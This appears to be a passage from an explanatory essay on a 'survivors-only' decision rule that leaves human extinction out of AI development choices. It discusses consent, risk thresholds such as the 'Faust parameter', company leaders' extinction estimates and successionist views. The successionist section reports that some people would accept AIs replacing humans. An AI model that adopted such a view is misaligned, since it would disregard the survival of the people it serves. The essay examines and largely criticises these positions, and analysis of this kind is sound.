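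Some people who reject the rule might accept the risk if the developer compensated them. Someone who counts extinction as zero would accept it if the developer could raise the value of survival from 100 to about 113, perhaps by sharing the profits. Someone who counts extinction as a loss of 100 would want it raised to about 132. The developer could make these payments only in futures where people survive.

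Asking everyone would be much harder. Patients can refuse medical treatment, but Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on the difficulty of extending this right to large projects. Almost no large project could go ahead if everyone affected had a veto, but without one they have not really given informed consent. Häggström accepts that individual consent does not suit decisions on this scale, but he thinks the companies still need the population's democratic consent. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. Writing in August 2025, he saw no sign of either.

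A national election would still leave out most of the people at risk. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, has about 4% of the world's population, and Bostrom observes that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. A majority could also impose the rule on a minority. If 60% of voters accepted it, they could approve a 99% risk of extinction for a gain of five points.

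Decker argues that imposing a risk on others cannot be wrong in itself, because people do it whenever they drive to work or talk to someone while they have the flu. Once critics argue about how much risk is too much, he says, they have accepted that consequences decide the question. Häggström agrees that nobody can avoid all risk to others. Even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War.

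But the comparison with driving works only because the risk is small and most people benefit from driving. A developer who follows the survivors-only rule cannot use this comparison, because the rule sets no limit on the risk of extinction as long as extinction is not certain.

Aaronson, the computer scientist who wrote about computing by survival, proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the largest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2% in 2023, reasoning that humanity faces many other dangers and AI might save it from them. Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he puts the current risk well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

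### Who has relied on the rule

No AI company, government official or prominent advocate of fast development is known to have defended a decision by leaving extinction out of it. The rule appears mostly in philosophy and online discussions, sometimes as a challenge to people who believe in many worlds but still worry about AI.

The public argument is mainly about how large the danger is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Nielsen thinks experts disagree mainly because they sincerely make different assumptions. He accepts that sceptics can make money from AI, but says they have a much stronger interest in staying alive.

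A sceptic would dispute the 20% in the example. If delay always cuts the risk to a quarter of its initial level, someone who assigns extinction a value of zero should build whenever the initial risk is below about 6.6%.

Company leaders have acknowledged the danger too. Häggström recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10–25%. Both signed a public statement about extinction from AI that year. Häggström suggests several reasons why they build anyway. They may think that someone else will if they don't, that their company would do it more responsibly than others, or that they can solve alignment in time. They also face commercial pressure.

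The claim that someone else will build powerful AI anyway can lead to the same choice as the survivors-only rule. If the claim is true, one company's decision hardly changes the chance of extinction, so leaving extinction out may be harmless. In the example, delay would then also carry a 20% risk, and building would score 80 to delay's 76 even with extinction counted as zero. But this argument depends on what rivals would do, which an agreement between companies could change. The survivors-only rule would favour building even without rivals.

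During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. The physicists did not ask the rest of humanity for permission, but they tried to work out how likely extinction was, which would have been pointless under the survivors-only rule.

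Decker and Bostrom argue for accepting a high risk from AI, but both take extinction into account. So do successionists, who think AIs should replace humans and may accept human extinction if it leads to a better world. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary that strongly opposes successionists, quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that human extinction would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back. It also reports estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These estimates are not survey results.

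Successionists put a value on what comes after humanity. If every extinction in the example led to an AI civilisation, building now would be better as long as that civilisation was worth more than about 68, compared with 100 for human survival. A successionist could therefore favour building now without believing that AIs would have a better future than humans. If the AIs turned out to feel nothing, a successionist who wanted as much well-being as possible would think building them had been a terrible mistake, but a follower of the survivors-only rule would not.

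People can also leave out extinction without meaning to. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) is one expert's response to a survey about how people can become more resilient as AI changes their lives. The expert objects that the questions seem to assume humans will still exist. The assumption does little harm in a question about which coping strategies to teach, because only living people can use them. But the survey also asked what people should do right now, and some possible answers would affect whether anyone survives.
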